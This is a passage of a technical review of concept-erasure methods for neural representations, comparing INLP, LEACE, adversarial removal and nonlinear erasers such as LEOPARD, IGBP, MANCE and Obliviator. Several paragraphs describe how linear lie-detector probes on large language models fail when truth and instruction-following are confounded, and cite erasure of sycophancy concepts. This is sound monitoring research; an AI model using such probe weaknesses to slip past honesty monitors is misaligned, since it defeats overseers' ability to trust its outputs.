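One way to avoid the collapse is to stop INLP as soon as task accuracy drops. The synthetic text allows a direct test of whether the classifier still uses the concept at that point, because a sentence can be lengthened or shortened without changing anything else. The test measures how far the classifier's predicted probability moves. With κ at 0.8, task accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP started. Stopping early would have kept a classifier that depended on sentence length more than the original did, as the mixing result predicts.

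### The spuriousness score

With real text this test is rarely possible. Nobody can change the gender of a tweet's author and be sure of how the text would have changed. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a spuriousness score that needs only labels. It looks at the minority group, the examples in which the task label and the concept label do not match in the usual way. On MultiNLI, these are contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. A classifier that relies on negation will do badly on such pairs. The score is

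ψ = |1 − A/A*|

where A is the classifier's accuracy on the minority group and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same group. If the clean classifier gets 90 percent right and the classifier under test gets 63 percent, ψ is 0.3.

The version of the spuriousness score for probes swaps the roles of task and concept. On the synthetic text, the probe's score rose close to its maximum of 1 in INLP's early rounds, which means the probe was relying heavily on task features. For task classifiers on the same data, the spuriousness score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct test.

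The score ψ can still be too high or too low. A classifier that guesses at random does not use the concept, but it gets half of the minority group right, so ψ is 0.44 if the clean classifier gets 90 percent. In the worked example, the score is too low. Erasure makes the classifier depend on p in the opposite direction to the original correlation, which raises its accuracy on the minority group from 97.7 to 99.8 percent. This gives a ψ of only 0.02, although changing p now has a large effect. Changing the concept in the input is the safer test where researchers can do it.

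### Adversarial removal

Kumar and colleagues reach a similar result for adversarial removal, which trains the model and a probe together and adjusts the representations so that the probe fails. Under assumptions like those above, they compare an encoder that removes the concept completely with one that keeps some of it. The encoder that keeps some of the concept can give the task classifier a wider margin without making the probe more accurate, so training can favour it.

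In their experiments, adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and it did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. When they started from a clean classifier on MultiNLI, adversarial training raised the score. Probe accuracy levelled off in proportion to κ instead of falling to 50 percent. They point out that this does not by itself show that removal failed, because even a perfect removal would leave the task features, which still predict the concept labels to the extent that the two sets of labels agree.

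### Replies and later evidence

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume a frozen representation. The proofs also assume separate features for the task and the concept, but this was meant to help the probe. In a real network the features may share directions, as in the autoencoders of Samanta and colleagues, and an eraser can then damage the task features even without any correlation. The proofs also require the task features to separate all the clean probe's margin points, which is more restrictive. However, the worked example shows that INLP can delete a correlated feature even when its first probe is clean, and the experiments did not impose any of these conditions.

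Replying to the criticism in an online forum, Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP paper, accepted that in some cases INLP finds a subspace very different from the true one, but wrote that "the methods are effective in practice". Ravfogel also noted that earlier work on concept erasure had already acknowledged the methods' reliance on correlation, and that researchers can try to measure how robust the subspace is, as the amnesic probing paper did.

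How effective the methods are depends on their purpose. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses linear erasure to improve document search. It removes information about language from numerical representations of Swiss court case summaries, then searches for summaries of the same case in another language. Erasure improved the results in every comparison except one, where they were already perfect. Language should be only weakly correlated with the content of these cases, because the same cases appear in different languages. Losing some other information is also acceptable in search as long as the right documents rank higher, but it is a bigger problem in amnesic probing.

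INLP co-authors Goldberg, Elazar and Ravfogel have since treated damage to correlated information as a problem to solve. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) write that representations encode many concepts that are often correlated with the target, so removing the target risks damaging them. Holstege, Ravfogel and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues among the works showing that erasure tends to remove other information, and measure the damage in larger language models.

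One experiment compared the probabilities that Llama models assigned to "he" and "she" as the next word in sentences about people in various professions. Each profession had one score for how strongly stereotypes link it to men and another for how far the word itself indicates a man, as "waiter" does and "waitress" does not. The aim was to erase the stereotype and keep the factual information. In Llama 3 8B, a one-point rise in the stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. But it also reduced the factor for the factual score from 19.0 to 7.7. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which is the same as mean projection for a two-valued concept, reduced the factual factor to 3.5. In Llama 2 7B, LEACE reduced the factual factor less, from 15.7 to 12.1, while SAL reduced it to 5.9.

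LEACE and SAL delete the same direction, so the gap between them comes from where they move the points. Where the points moved made no difference to the classifier in the two-dimensional example above, but it can matter in a frozen language model, which has many other dimensions.

Holstege and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation, using BERT to recognise biographies of professors while erasing gender. They fitted the erasers to data in which gender and profession were correlated and tested on data in which they were not. When the correlation was strong, LEACE and SAL removed a significant part of the covariance between the representations and the profession label. The concern about correlated features therefore applies not only to INLP but also to erasers that do not depend on a maximum-margin probe. These models had not been trained to ignore gender, however, so the experiment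 is not a clean-classifier test.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines probes without erasing anything. It uses generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controls the correlations between pairs of these properties. Probes trained on representations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, tracked their own concepts equally well up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then got worse. For two evenly balanced labels, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a κ of 0.75, yet Kumar and colleagues saw accuracy collapse at a κ of 0.6, a weaker correlation. The two findings are compatible because INLP keeps training new probes after the first. Even if the first probe finds mainly the concept, the later ones can use only what is left, including the correlated features.

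Mueller and colleagues also changed the models' representations to strengthen one concept at a time. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For one type of autoencoder on Pythia-70M, the change in the intended concept averaged about 0.3 times the combined change in the other concepts. This ratio was almost the same whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so removing correlations from a dataset may not be enough to make an intervention selective.

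The danger of training on correlated data is easy to see in much larger models. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes that earlier researchers had trained to detect true or honest answers. In most training data for such probes, truthful answers also follow the model's instructions. The new test data reversed this correlation. In one example, the model is asked to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but only the incorrect answer uses square brackets, while the correct one uses another kind.

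On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4 on this test, so they usually ranked the false answers as more truthful. The exception was a probe whose scores were reversed on other tests. The probe with the most training data, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.032, so a large training set did not solve the problem. An eraser fitted to data with the same correlation could delete information about compliance when it was meant to delete information about truth.

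von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly, so that truth and compliance pointed in opposite directions. It scored 1.0 on the same test. This remedy works only for correlations that researchers have thought of. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes passed the compliance test and two others almost perfectly. It still scored only 0.171 when the researchers placed true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, which suggests that it was relying on some other correlated feature that they had not identified.

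## How a concept remains after linear erasure

An eraser that removes more than the target concept can still leave some of that concept behind. In the worked example, a nonlinear classifier could still recover p after LEACE. A neural network's own nonlinear layers may be able to recover an erased concept in the same way.

### Two groups with the same mean

The simplest example has four equally large clusters of points, one in each quadrant of a plane. Opposite quadrants share a concept value.

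| Centre of cluster | Concept | x₁ · x₂ | Absolute value of x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | + | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | − | −1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | − | −1 | 0 |

Both concept groups have mean (0, 0), so the data already satisfy linear guardedness. LEACE makes the smallest change that achieves this condition, so it leaves the data unchanged. INLP also removes nothing, because its probe minimises a convex loss and can do no better than give every point the same score. The concept can still be recovered exactly from the product x₁ · x₂, which is 1 for one group and −1 for the other.

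As with the 20 nouns earlier, a linear rule can still be fairly accurate. The rule "+ if x₁ + x₂ is above 1" classifies three of the four clusters correctly.

A neural network can make the concept linearly readable again with two ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. If one unit receives x₁ + x₂ and the other receives −x₁ − x₂, their outputs add up to the absolute value of x₁ + x₂, which is 2 for every "+" cluster and 0 for every "−" cluster. The next layer can read the concept from this total with a single weight and a threshold. The eraser's guarantee therefore does not extend past the layer where researchers apply it.

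The two groups differ in their covariance. In the "+" group, x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign, while in the "−" group they have opposite signs. LEACE's formula contains the covariance of all the data together, so differences in covariance between the groups don't affect it. Avitan and colleagues found such differences in real representations after LEACE. For concepts with two values, the two directions with the largest differences were enough to capture them in all 119 settings they tested, and further directions mostly added noise. In the quadrant example, these two directions are the diagonals, with the "+" clusters spread along one and the "−" clusters along the other.

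A linear map could remove the concept here by deleting x₁. This would leave only x₂, which is positive for half of each group and so can't be used to predict the concept. But deleting x₁ would also discard half the representation, and a method that only checks linear probes doesn't require it.

### How much neural networks recover

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed this problem in word vectors from which earlier researchers had tried to remove gender bias. Words previously associated with men still clustered together, as did words associated with women, and a classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

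More recent erasers with stronger guarantees leave similar traces of the concept. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three standard datasets and then trained neural networks to predict the erased concept.

| Representations | Concept | Accuracy of guessing | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | Whether a word is associated with men or women | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
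| BERT's representations of short biographies | Gender of the person described | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Representations of tweets from a sentiment model | Race label, based on dialect | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

For biographies, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE reduced linear probes to chance accuracy. A neural network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy after LEACE on the same kind of data. The word vectors are a striking case because the dataset's creators used a linear measurement to label the words, sorting them by how far their vectors extend along a single gender direction. The dimensions left after LEACE still contained enough information to recover almost every label.

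LEACE made the concept harder to learn, but much less so than erasers designed to stop nonlinear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured description length, which reflects how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. For gender in biographies, LEACE raised it from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while the other erasers raised it to about 190 or more.

These networks may have recovered some of the information from correlated features such as profession. Profession alone could hardly give 98.6 percent accuracy, because many professions include both men and women, but the experiment does not show how much of the accuracy comes from the concept features.

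Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes in the image model DINOv2. They trained the model to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which the background always matched the type of bird, and used LEACE to erase the background at layer 9 during training. A newly trained linear probe detected the background with an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The two background groups had the same mean but different covariances, as in the quadrant example. A nonlinear probe restricted to the two directions in which the representations varied most still reached 0.842.

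Unlike the frozen models in amnesic probing, this model could adapt to the eraser. The background predicted the correct answer perfectly, so training favoured any form of background information that LEACE did not remove. The outcome also depended on the layer, and when Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer, the nonlinear probe failed too. Nonlinear recovery is therefore common but not inevitable, and researchers have to test for it in each case. For this reason, He and colleagues include nonlinear classifiers when they test erasers.

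### Leaks through the output layer

A concept can become readable again even when no hidden layers follow the erasure. In their main experiments, Elazar and colleagues erased properties after BERT's last layer, so only the output layer processed the result. This layer scores each word in the vocabulary with a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The papers that introduced INLP and amnesic probing implied that such a layer could not recover a linearly erased concept, because the layer is linear.

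In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues found a flaw in this argument. The scores are linear, but the model answers with the highest-scoring word, and picking the highest score is nonlinear. They proved that the argument holds under one assumption for a classifier with two possible answers, but can fail for a classifier with more.

#### Two possible answers

Suppose a classifier screens job applications after researchers have erased gender from the representations. It answers "invite" if θ·x + φ is positive, where x is the applicant's representation, and "reject" otherwise. Someone who sees only these answers can try to guess each applicant's gender by making the same guess every time, or by guessing one gender for "invite" and the other for "reject". The second strategy is a linear classifier for gender, because it depends only on the sign of θ·x + φ. If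 it did better than the first, the erasure would have failed.

To make this argument exact, Ravfogel and colleagues assume that every classifier outputs only two probabilities, δ on one side of its boundary and 1 − δ on the other. They call this discretization. An ordinary linear classifier gives more extreme probabilities to points further from the boundary, whereas the answer "invite" is the same for every point on its side of the boundary.

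The 20 nouns show why the assumption matters. Their representation linearly guards grammatical number, yet a two-answer classifier based on the sign reveals the number of 18 of them. A discretized classifier with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would also predict number well from this representation. Number is therefore not guarded against discretized classifiers, and the theorem does not apply. LEACE guarantees only ordinary linear guardedness, so it does not by itself meet the theorem's condition.

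Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version based on accuracy, which needs no discretization but requires the two concept values to be equally common. Suppose that no linear classifier can predict gender from the erased representations with more than 52 percent accuracy, and that the screening classifier's invitation rates for men and women differ by g. Guessing applicants' gender from whether they are invited is then right with probability 1/2 + g/2. This cannot exceed 0.52, so g is at most 0.04, or four percentage points. The limit holds even if suitable applicants are mostly of one gender.

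#### More than two answers

With more answers, an observer can group them in ways that no single straight line could. The four clusters provide an example. A classifier with four classes gives each class a pair of weights that point into one quadrant, which leads to these scores:

| Point | Concept | Class 1, weights (1, 1) | Class 2, weights (−1, 1) | Class 3, weights (−1, −1) | Class 4, weights (1, −1) |
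|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | + | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | − | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | − | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

In every column, the average score is zero for both concept groups, so the scores linearly guard the concept. But the highest score in each row identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the concept. An observer who sees only the predicted class can always identify the concept correctly by guessing "+" for classes 1 and 3 and "−" for classes 2 and 4.

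Classifiers of this kind usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. With the weights above, the correct class gets a probability of 78 percent. Tripling all the weights raises this to 99.5 percent, and even larger weights can bring it arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

Even three classes would be enough. If their scores are x₁ + x₂, a constant 1, and −x₁ − x₂, the second class has the highest score only for the two "−" clusters.

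Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose straight boundaries divide the space into regions, and all the points in a region share a concept value. Then there is a softmax classifier whose answers reveal the concept almost completely, even though the representations linearly guard it. This classifier need not be good at any useful task. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words, which is more than enough answers to reveal the concept, but whether its choices do so depends on its weights.

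### What can leak and what does

Ravfogel and colleagues tested both possibilities on the dataset of short biographies, using BERT's representations. They erased gender with RLACE, a method that trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other until the classifier can no longer predict the concept. Afterwards, linear classifiers were at most two percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

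They then trained two kinds of classifier on the erased representations. The ordinary kind learned to tell two professions apart, and they trained a second classifier to predict gender from its outputs. They repeated this for 15 randomly chosen pairs of professions. They trained the adversarial kind jointly with the second classifier, so that its outputs would reveal as much about gender as possible, rather than to tell professions apart.

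With two possible answers, the adversarial classifiers revealed some information about gender, which suggests that RLACE did not work perfectly on new data. The ordinary profession classifiers revealed much less. With four to eight possible answers, the adversarial classifiers revealed almost all of the gender information. This is also another measurement of nonlinear recovery, because the two classifiers together form a small neural network with four to eight hidden units.

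The first result shows what happened with ordinary training, and the second shows what is possible when someone designs a classifier to leak. The two are not directly comparable because the ordinary classifiers distinguished only two professions, and the theory predicts little leakage in that case. The experiment does not measure how much an ordinary classifier with many professions would leak.

Saillenfest and Lemberger provide some evidence on ordinary classifiers with nonlinear layers. They trained neural networks to label tweets as happy or sad, using data with equal numbers of each sentiment and each race label. Before erasure, the share of tweets that the networks labelled happy differed by about 13 percentage points between the two race labels. LEACE reduced this gap by only about a third, to about 8.5 points. After LEACE, a network trained to predict the race label was still right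 84.5 percent of the time, which means that the share of tweets it assigned to a given race label differed by 69 points between the two groups. The sentiment gap thus reflected only a small part of the race information left in the representations.

In amnesic probing, the output layer's weights are fixed before the erasure, so they were not chosen to reveal the erased concept. This makes a complete leak less likely but does not limit how much of the concept can leak into the model's answers. Researchers can measure the leak by training a classifier to predict the concept from those answers. If the classifier succeeds, unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

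### Recovery in later layers

Erasing a concept at an earlier layer leaves more layers that could restore it. Elazar and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer BERT model. They used INLP to erase a concept at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and trained a new linear probe at each of them. The concepts they tested were coarse part of speech, named entities such as people and places, and the beginnings and ends of phrases.

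They ran each test in two settings. In the unmasked setting, BERT sees every word. In the masked setting, a placeholder hides the word in question and BERT has to infer it from the context. The results for part of speech were almost opposite:

| Setting | Where INLP deleted part of speech | Probes at later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | One of the first seven layers | 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points below their usual accuracy |
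| Unmasked | A layer in the second part of the network | 16.6 to 46.4 percentage points below their usual accuracy |
| Masked | Second layer | 32.7 to 42.1 percent accuracy, where always guessing the most common tag gives about 32 |

Without any deletion, probes in the unmasked setting were more than 80 percent accurate at every layer. They therefore still recovered most of the information after an early deletion, although INLP had made it unreadable at the layer where INLP was applied. In the masked setting, part of speech was easier to recover after deletions in the upper layers than in the lower ones, but the other properties followed no consistent pattern. Elazar and colleagues did not explain these differences.

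Erasing part of speech at an early layer in the unmasked setting is thus a weak test of whether BERT uses it, because the erasure tests only whether the model depends on the linear copy at that layer. If the predictions do not change, later layers may have relied on a restored copy.

### Where the restored information comes from

One possible source is the word's own vector, where part of speech may survive in nonlinear form. A later layer can make it linear again, as the two ReLU units do in the quadrant example. In the unmasked setting, the vector probably also still identifies the word. Many words are almost always the same part of speech, so a later layer could recover the part of speech from the word's identity.

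The information could also come from other words, because each BERT layer has an attention step that copies information between positions in the text. INLP removes each word's own part of speech from that word's vector, but a neighbouring vector may contain the same fact in a different form. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the vector for the second "the" might indicate that a noun comes next. An eraser trained to remove the part of speech of "the" would not necessarily remove this, and the next attention step could copy it to "keys". Elazar and colleagues also did not apply the projection to BERT's special tokens, which mark boundaries in the text, so information could have passed through these unchanged.

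INLP may also have left a linear trace, because its stopping rule is weaker than linear guardedness. Later layers could then amplify it.

Each of these explanations would account for a rise in a linear probe's accuracy at a later layer, so the test cannot distinguish them. Training a nonlinear probe at the layer of the erasure would show whether the word's own vector still contains the property. Blocking attention to other positions would show whether later layers can restore it without the context. Researchers can also erase the property at every layer, which removes each restored linear copy before the next layer can use it.

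The masked results are evidence against the idea that BERT can always rebuild part of speech from context. When the word is hidden, context is the only source of this information, and the ten layers after the deletion at the second layer restored very little of it. However, INLP deletes hundreds of the 768 directions to remove part of speech from BERT's last layer. If it deleted as many at the second layer, it may also have damaged the information about context that the later layers needed.

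The image model of Fel and colleagues provides clearer evidence that a concept can survive in nonlinear form. After LEACE was applied at layer 9, linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. A nonlinear probe's high score at layer 9 shows that the information was still present there, so later layers could have recovered it from that layer, although they may also have had another source.

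*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) points towards the attention step instead. It examined how the model AION-1 estimates a galaxy's redshift, a measure of how far its light has shifted towards longer wavelengths, which indicates its distance. The model receives brightness measurements and an image, which it splits into hundreds of small patches. The concept studied was the galaxy's spatial extent, or how widely its light is spread.

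The researchers first changed the concept, spatial extent, in the input by replacing each galaxy's image with a compact spot of the same brightness. R², the share of variation in redshift that the model's estimates explained, fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The drop was largest for the most extended galaxies, for which the spot was most misleading. This is direct evidence that the model uses spatial extent.

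They then erased spatial extent with LEACE after the first of the model's 12 blocks. A linear probe on the average of all the patches and measurements had an R² of 0.903 before the erasure and 0 after it. Immediately after the attention step of the second block, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure. The information had therefore returned before the nonlinear units in the rest of that block acted on it. LEACE's guarantee covered only the unweighted average. Attention gives some positions more weight than others, and a differently weighted average may still contain the concept. But attention weights are a nonlinear function of the representations, so the result does not rule out that the concept survived in a nonlinear form.

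Information about spatial extent was also spread widely to begin with. The attention step of the first block has 12 parallel parts, called heads, and Zhang and colleagues could predict spatial extent to some degree from each of them. The best head alone gave an R² of 0.767, while the other 11 together gave 0.771. Switching off the best head changed the accuracy of the redshift estimates by less than 0.002, so a researcher who had tested only that head would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use spatial extent.

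The restored information did not fully make up for the erasure. At the end of the network, a linear probe for redshift had an R² of 0.865 with the erasure and 0.918 without it. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered R² by only 0.011. Erasure can therefore harm the model's later computations even when the concept is almost as readable one layer later as it was before.

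## Erasers that also remove nonlinear information

Elazar and colleagues hoped that nonlinear erasers would replace INLP in amnesic probing. Several such erasers now exist, and the best reduce the accuracy of nonlinear probes to close to chance on standard datasets. However, none has a proof comparable to LEACE's that applies to real data, and some produce vectors that the original network cannot process.

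A behavioural test has two requirements besides a low probe score. The edited vector must have as many dimensions as the original, because the next layer only accepts inputs of that size. It must also resemble the network's usual representations, or the network may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Erasing in a kernel feature space

Kernel methods find nonlinear patterns by expanding each representation into a longer list of features, such as the squares and products of its numbers, and applying a linear method to that list. A kernel function computes the similarity of two expanded lists without writing them out, so the lists can be infinitely long.

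Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at nonlinear erasure in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. They trained a projection and a linear classifier against each other, as RLACE does, but in a kernel's expanded feature space. The projection kept classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering gender from word vectors, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover it. They concluded that completely removing a nonlinear concept was still an open problem.

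The four-cluster example shows why the protection may not transfer. Suppose a kernel expands (x₁, x₂) into x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Only the average of x₁x₂ differs between the two concept groups, so a linear eraser deletes x₁x₂ and leaves the rest. Another nonlinear classifier can then recover x₁x₂ by multiplying x₁ and x₂.

The result is also hard to turn back into an ordinary representation. After the deletion, the point (1, 1) has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and a product of 0, and no point in the plane has these features. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a small network to find a vector of the original size whose features come as close as possible to the erased ones. Researchers can insert this vector into the model, but it only approximates the erasure.

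Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, try to block nonlinear classifiers in general, not just those that share one kernel. Their method, Obliviator, relies on a measure of dependence called HSIC. It adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the two are statistically independent. Obliviator repeats two steps:

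1. Train a small neural network to transform the representations so that their HSIC with the concept labels falls. The training objective also rewards dependence on the original representations and, if available, on the labels of a task that the researcher wants to preserve.
2. Among functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the concept, find those that preserve the most of this other information. Their values become the new representation.

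Akbari and colleagues reduced the accuracy of neural networks and support vector machines to close to chance on three datasets. The best earlier methods they tested left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

Obliviator outputs a new set of features, and their number depends on how many functions the second step keeps. At one stage, it had reduced BERT's 768 numbers to three. Avitan and colleagues point out that researchers can test such an output with probes but cannot insert it into the network as it is.

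### Matching distributions with a projection

Saillenfest and Lemberger avoid this problem by choosing a linear map with a nonlinear criterion. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the concept groups have the same distribution, not just the same mean. In the four-cluster example, keeping only x₂ achieves this.

To use LEOPARD, a researcher first chooses how many dimensions to keep. Training then adjusts the projection to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the groups' average features in a kernel space. With LEOPARD's Gaussian kernel, this distance is zero only if the groups have identical distributions, in which case no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. Training approaches zero but doesn't reach it. LEOPARD works better if LEACE first removes the difference between the groups' means.

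LEOPARD's projected vectors have as many entries as the originals, so researchers can put them back into the network. But LEOPARD often has to delete most of the space. On BERT's representations of biographies, it kept 150 of 768 dimensions. This reduced the accuracy of gender probes from 99.4 to 55.9 percent, where guessing gives 53.5, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. On tweets, it kept only 15 dimensions, yet probes still predicted the race label with 57.2 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50.

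### Following the gradient of a nonlinear probe

INLP moves each point onto a linear probe's decision boundary. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extend this to neural probes, whose boundaries are curved. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a neural probe with score f(x) and computes the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the score rises fastest at x. It then replaces x with

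x′ = x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

and repeats the process with a new probe. If the probe is linear and has no offset, the gradient is its weight vector and the formula is the same as INLP's.

For a curved boundary, a single step is only an approximation. Suppose the probe's score in the four-cluster example is x₁x₂. At (1, 1), the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the point moves to (0.5, 0.5). The score falls to 0.25 but stays positive, so it still reveals the concept.

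IGBP removes much more gender information from word vectors than INLP does, but it does not block all nonlinear classifiers. A nonlinear support vector machine recovered gender with 69.9 percent accuracy after IGBP, compared with 94.4 percent after INLP and 96.2 percent after the kernel method of 2022. IGBP reduced the vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.387.

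IGBP also returns vectors of the original length. One of Kumar and colleagues' criticisms of INLP is that it shrinks representations towards zero. Iskander and colleagues argue that IGBP avoids this because a nonlinear probe does not force the method to delete whole dimensions. Kumar and colleagues' main criticism still applies, because if the neural probe relies on a correlated feature, its gradient points along that feature and IGBP changes it.

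### Keeping edits close to natural representations

A gradient can also push a vector into a region that the network never normally produces. Avitan and colleagues assume that natural representations occupy a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold, and that edits along this region do less damage. The full version of their method, MANCE, works as follows:

1. Apply LEACE, then delete the two directions in which the concept groups' covariances differ most.
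2. Train a neural probe and compute its gradient at each representation.
3. Find the nearest unedited representations, and the main directions in which they vary.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to directions with more variation.
5. Move the representation along the result by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 60 rounds, recomputing the gradient in every round but retraining the probe only every eight rounds.

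The researchers tested MANCE on 13 language models with three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For each concept they chose a control property, such as profession for gender, and limited how far a probe's accuracy on that property could fall. With a limit of three percentage points, new neural probes predicted the concept no better than chance on average after MANCE, compared with 9.4 points above chance after IGBP and 18.6 after LEACE. MANCE stayed within the limit in 37 of the 39 combinations of model and concept, and its average covers only those 37. When the researchers removed the manifold constraint but kept the rest of the method, the probes were 9.8 points above chance, and only 30 combinations stayed within the limit.

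MANCE's output has the original length and stays closer to natural representations than an unconstrained edit would, so it is better suited to behavioural tests than Obliviator. But Avitan and colleagues measured both leakage and damage with probes, which do not show how a frozen model's later layers respond. MANCE is also slow, taking about eight minutes on one set of representations compared with a few seconds for LEACE, and it has to look up neighbours again for every new input.

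### Separating the concept with an autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder with a simpler objective. An encoder turns the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it. A penalty based on HSIC pushes the code towards independence from the concept.

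They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of the concept, the code keeps everything else in the representation. The proof assumes that this other information is also independent of the concept. Training on real data achieves neither perfect reconstruction nor a fully independent code.

The results on BERT's representations of biographies show how much the designs differ. The first three rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the rest from Simai and colleagues. The two papers used different probes, so small differences between their results mean little.

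| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder, without profession labels | about 56% | about 74% |

Earlier erasers therefore did some avoidable damage. The amount of damage also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved information about profession better on a newer DeepSeek model than on BERT, and they suggest that the newer model separates gender and profession more cleanly.

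The network cannot use the autoencoder's code directly, and decoding it requires a concept value, which puts the concept back. The decoder can, however, swap one value for another. Simai and colleagues used it to change "toxic" to "non-toxic" at the last layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. When they replaced the model's vectors with decoded ones, the text became unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how unexpected the text is to the unmodified model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error, not the loss of toxicity. An autoencoder with a larger code, trained on more positions in the text, reduced perplexity to 10.9.

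Adding only the difference between the two decoded versions to the original vector produced better text. At the standard strength, perplexity was 3.81 and the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074. This method swaps the concept's value instead of erasing the concept, which comes closer to the definition of use.

The Qwen experiment shows why probes alone can't determine whether an edited vector is suitable for a behavioural test. A researcher who saw only the first version's output might conclude that the model needs toxicity information to write at all.

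### Testing whether the concept is gone

Without a guarantee, researchers have to rely on the classifiers they try, and the results can mislead them. Akbari and colleagues tested a simplified eraser with a single encoder. Neural probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine recovered the erased attribute with about 80 percent accuracy. Neural probes did about as well once the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which showed that the first probes had failed to learn information that was still there.

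Simai and colleagues found a smaller gap on tweets. After erasure, a neural probe predicted the race label with 52.9 percent accuracy and a method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3 percent, compared with 50.1 percent for guessing. They also tested for dependence between the code and the label by comparing their HSIC with its value after shuffling the labels. With samples of 1,000 tweets they detected none in 20 tests, but with samples of 5,000 they detected it in 13. The erasure was therefore incomplete, although the HSIC was at least 84 times lower than in the unerased representations.

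A reversible map does not delete information. In the toxicity experiment, an affine map that matched the groups' means and covariances reduced probe accuracy from 86.8 to 71.3 percent. Reversing the map raised accuracy to 84.9 percent.

### More complete erasure removes more correlated information

Even a perfect nonlinear eraser would not solve the problem of correlated features. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation where they controlled how strongly the concept depended on other information. Each example had three independent random numbers, u₀, u₁ and u₂, and a concept with four values. To set the concept, they computed the score

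s = αu₀ + √(1 − α²) ε

where ε is random noise, and divided the scores into four equally large groups. When α is 0, the concept is unrelated to u₀. When α is 1, it records which quarter of the distribution u₀ falls in. A fixed function then combined the three numbers and the concept into a representation of 16 numbers.

They trained a new autoencoder for each of nine values of α. At every value, neural probes predicted the concept from the code with about 25 percent accuracy, which is chance, and the code preserved u₁ and u₂ almost perfectly. It preserved less of u₀ as α grew, but most of u₀ survived up to an α of about 0.5. This loss is unavoidable, because a code that preserved u₀ accurately would also reveal the concept.

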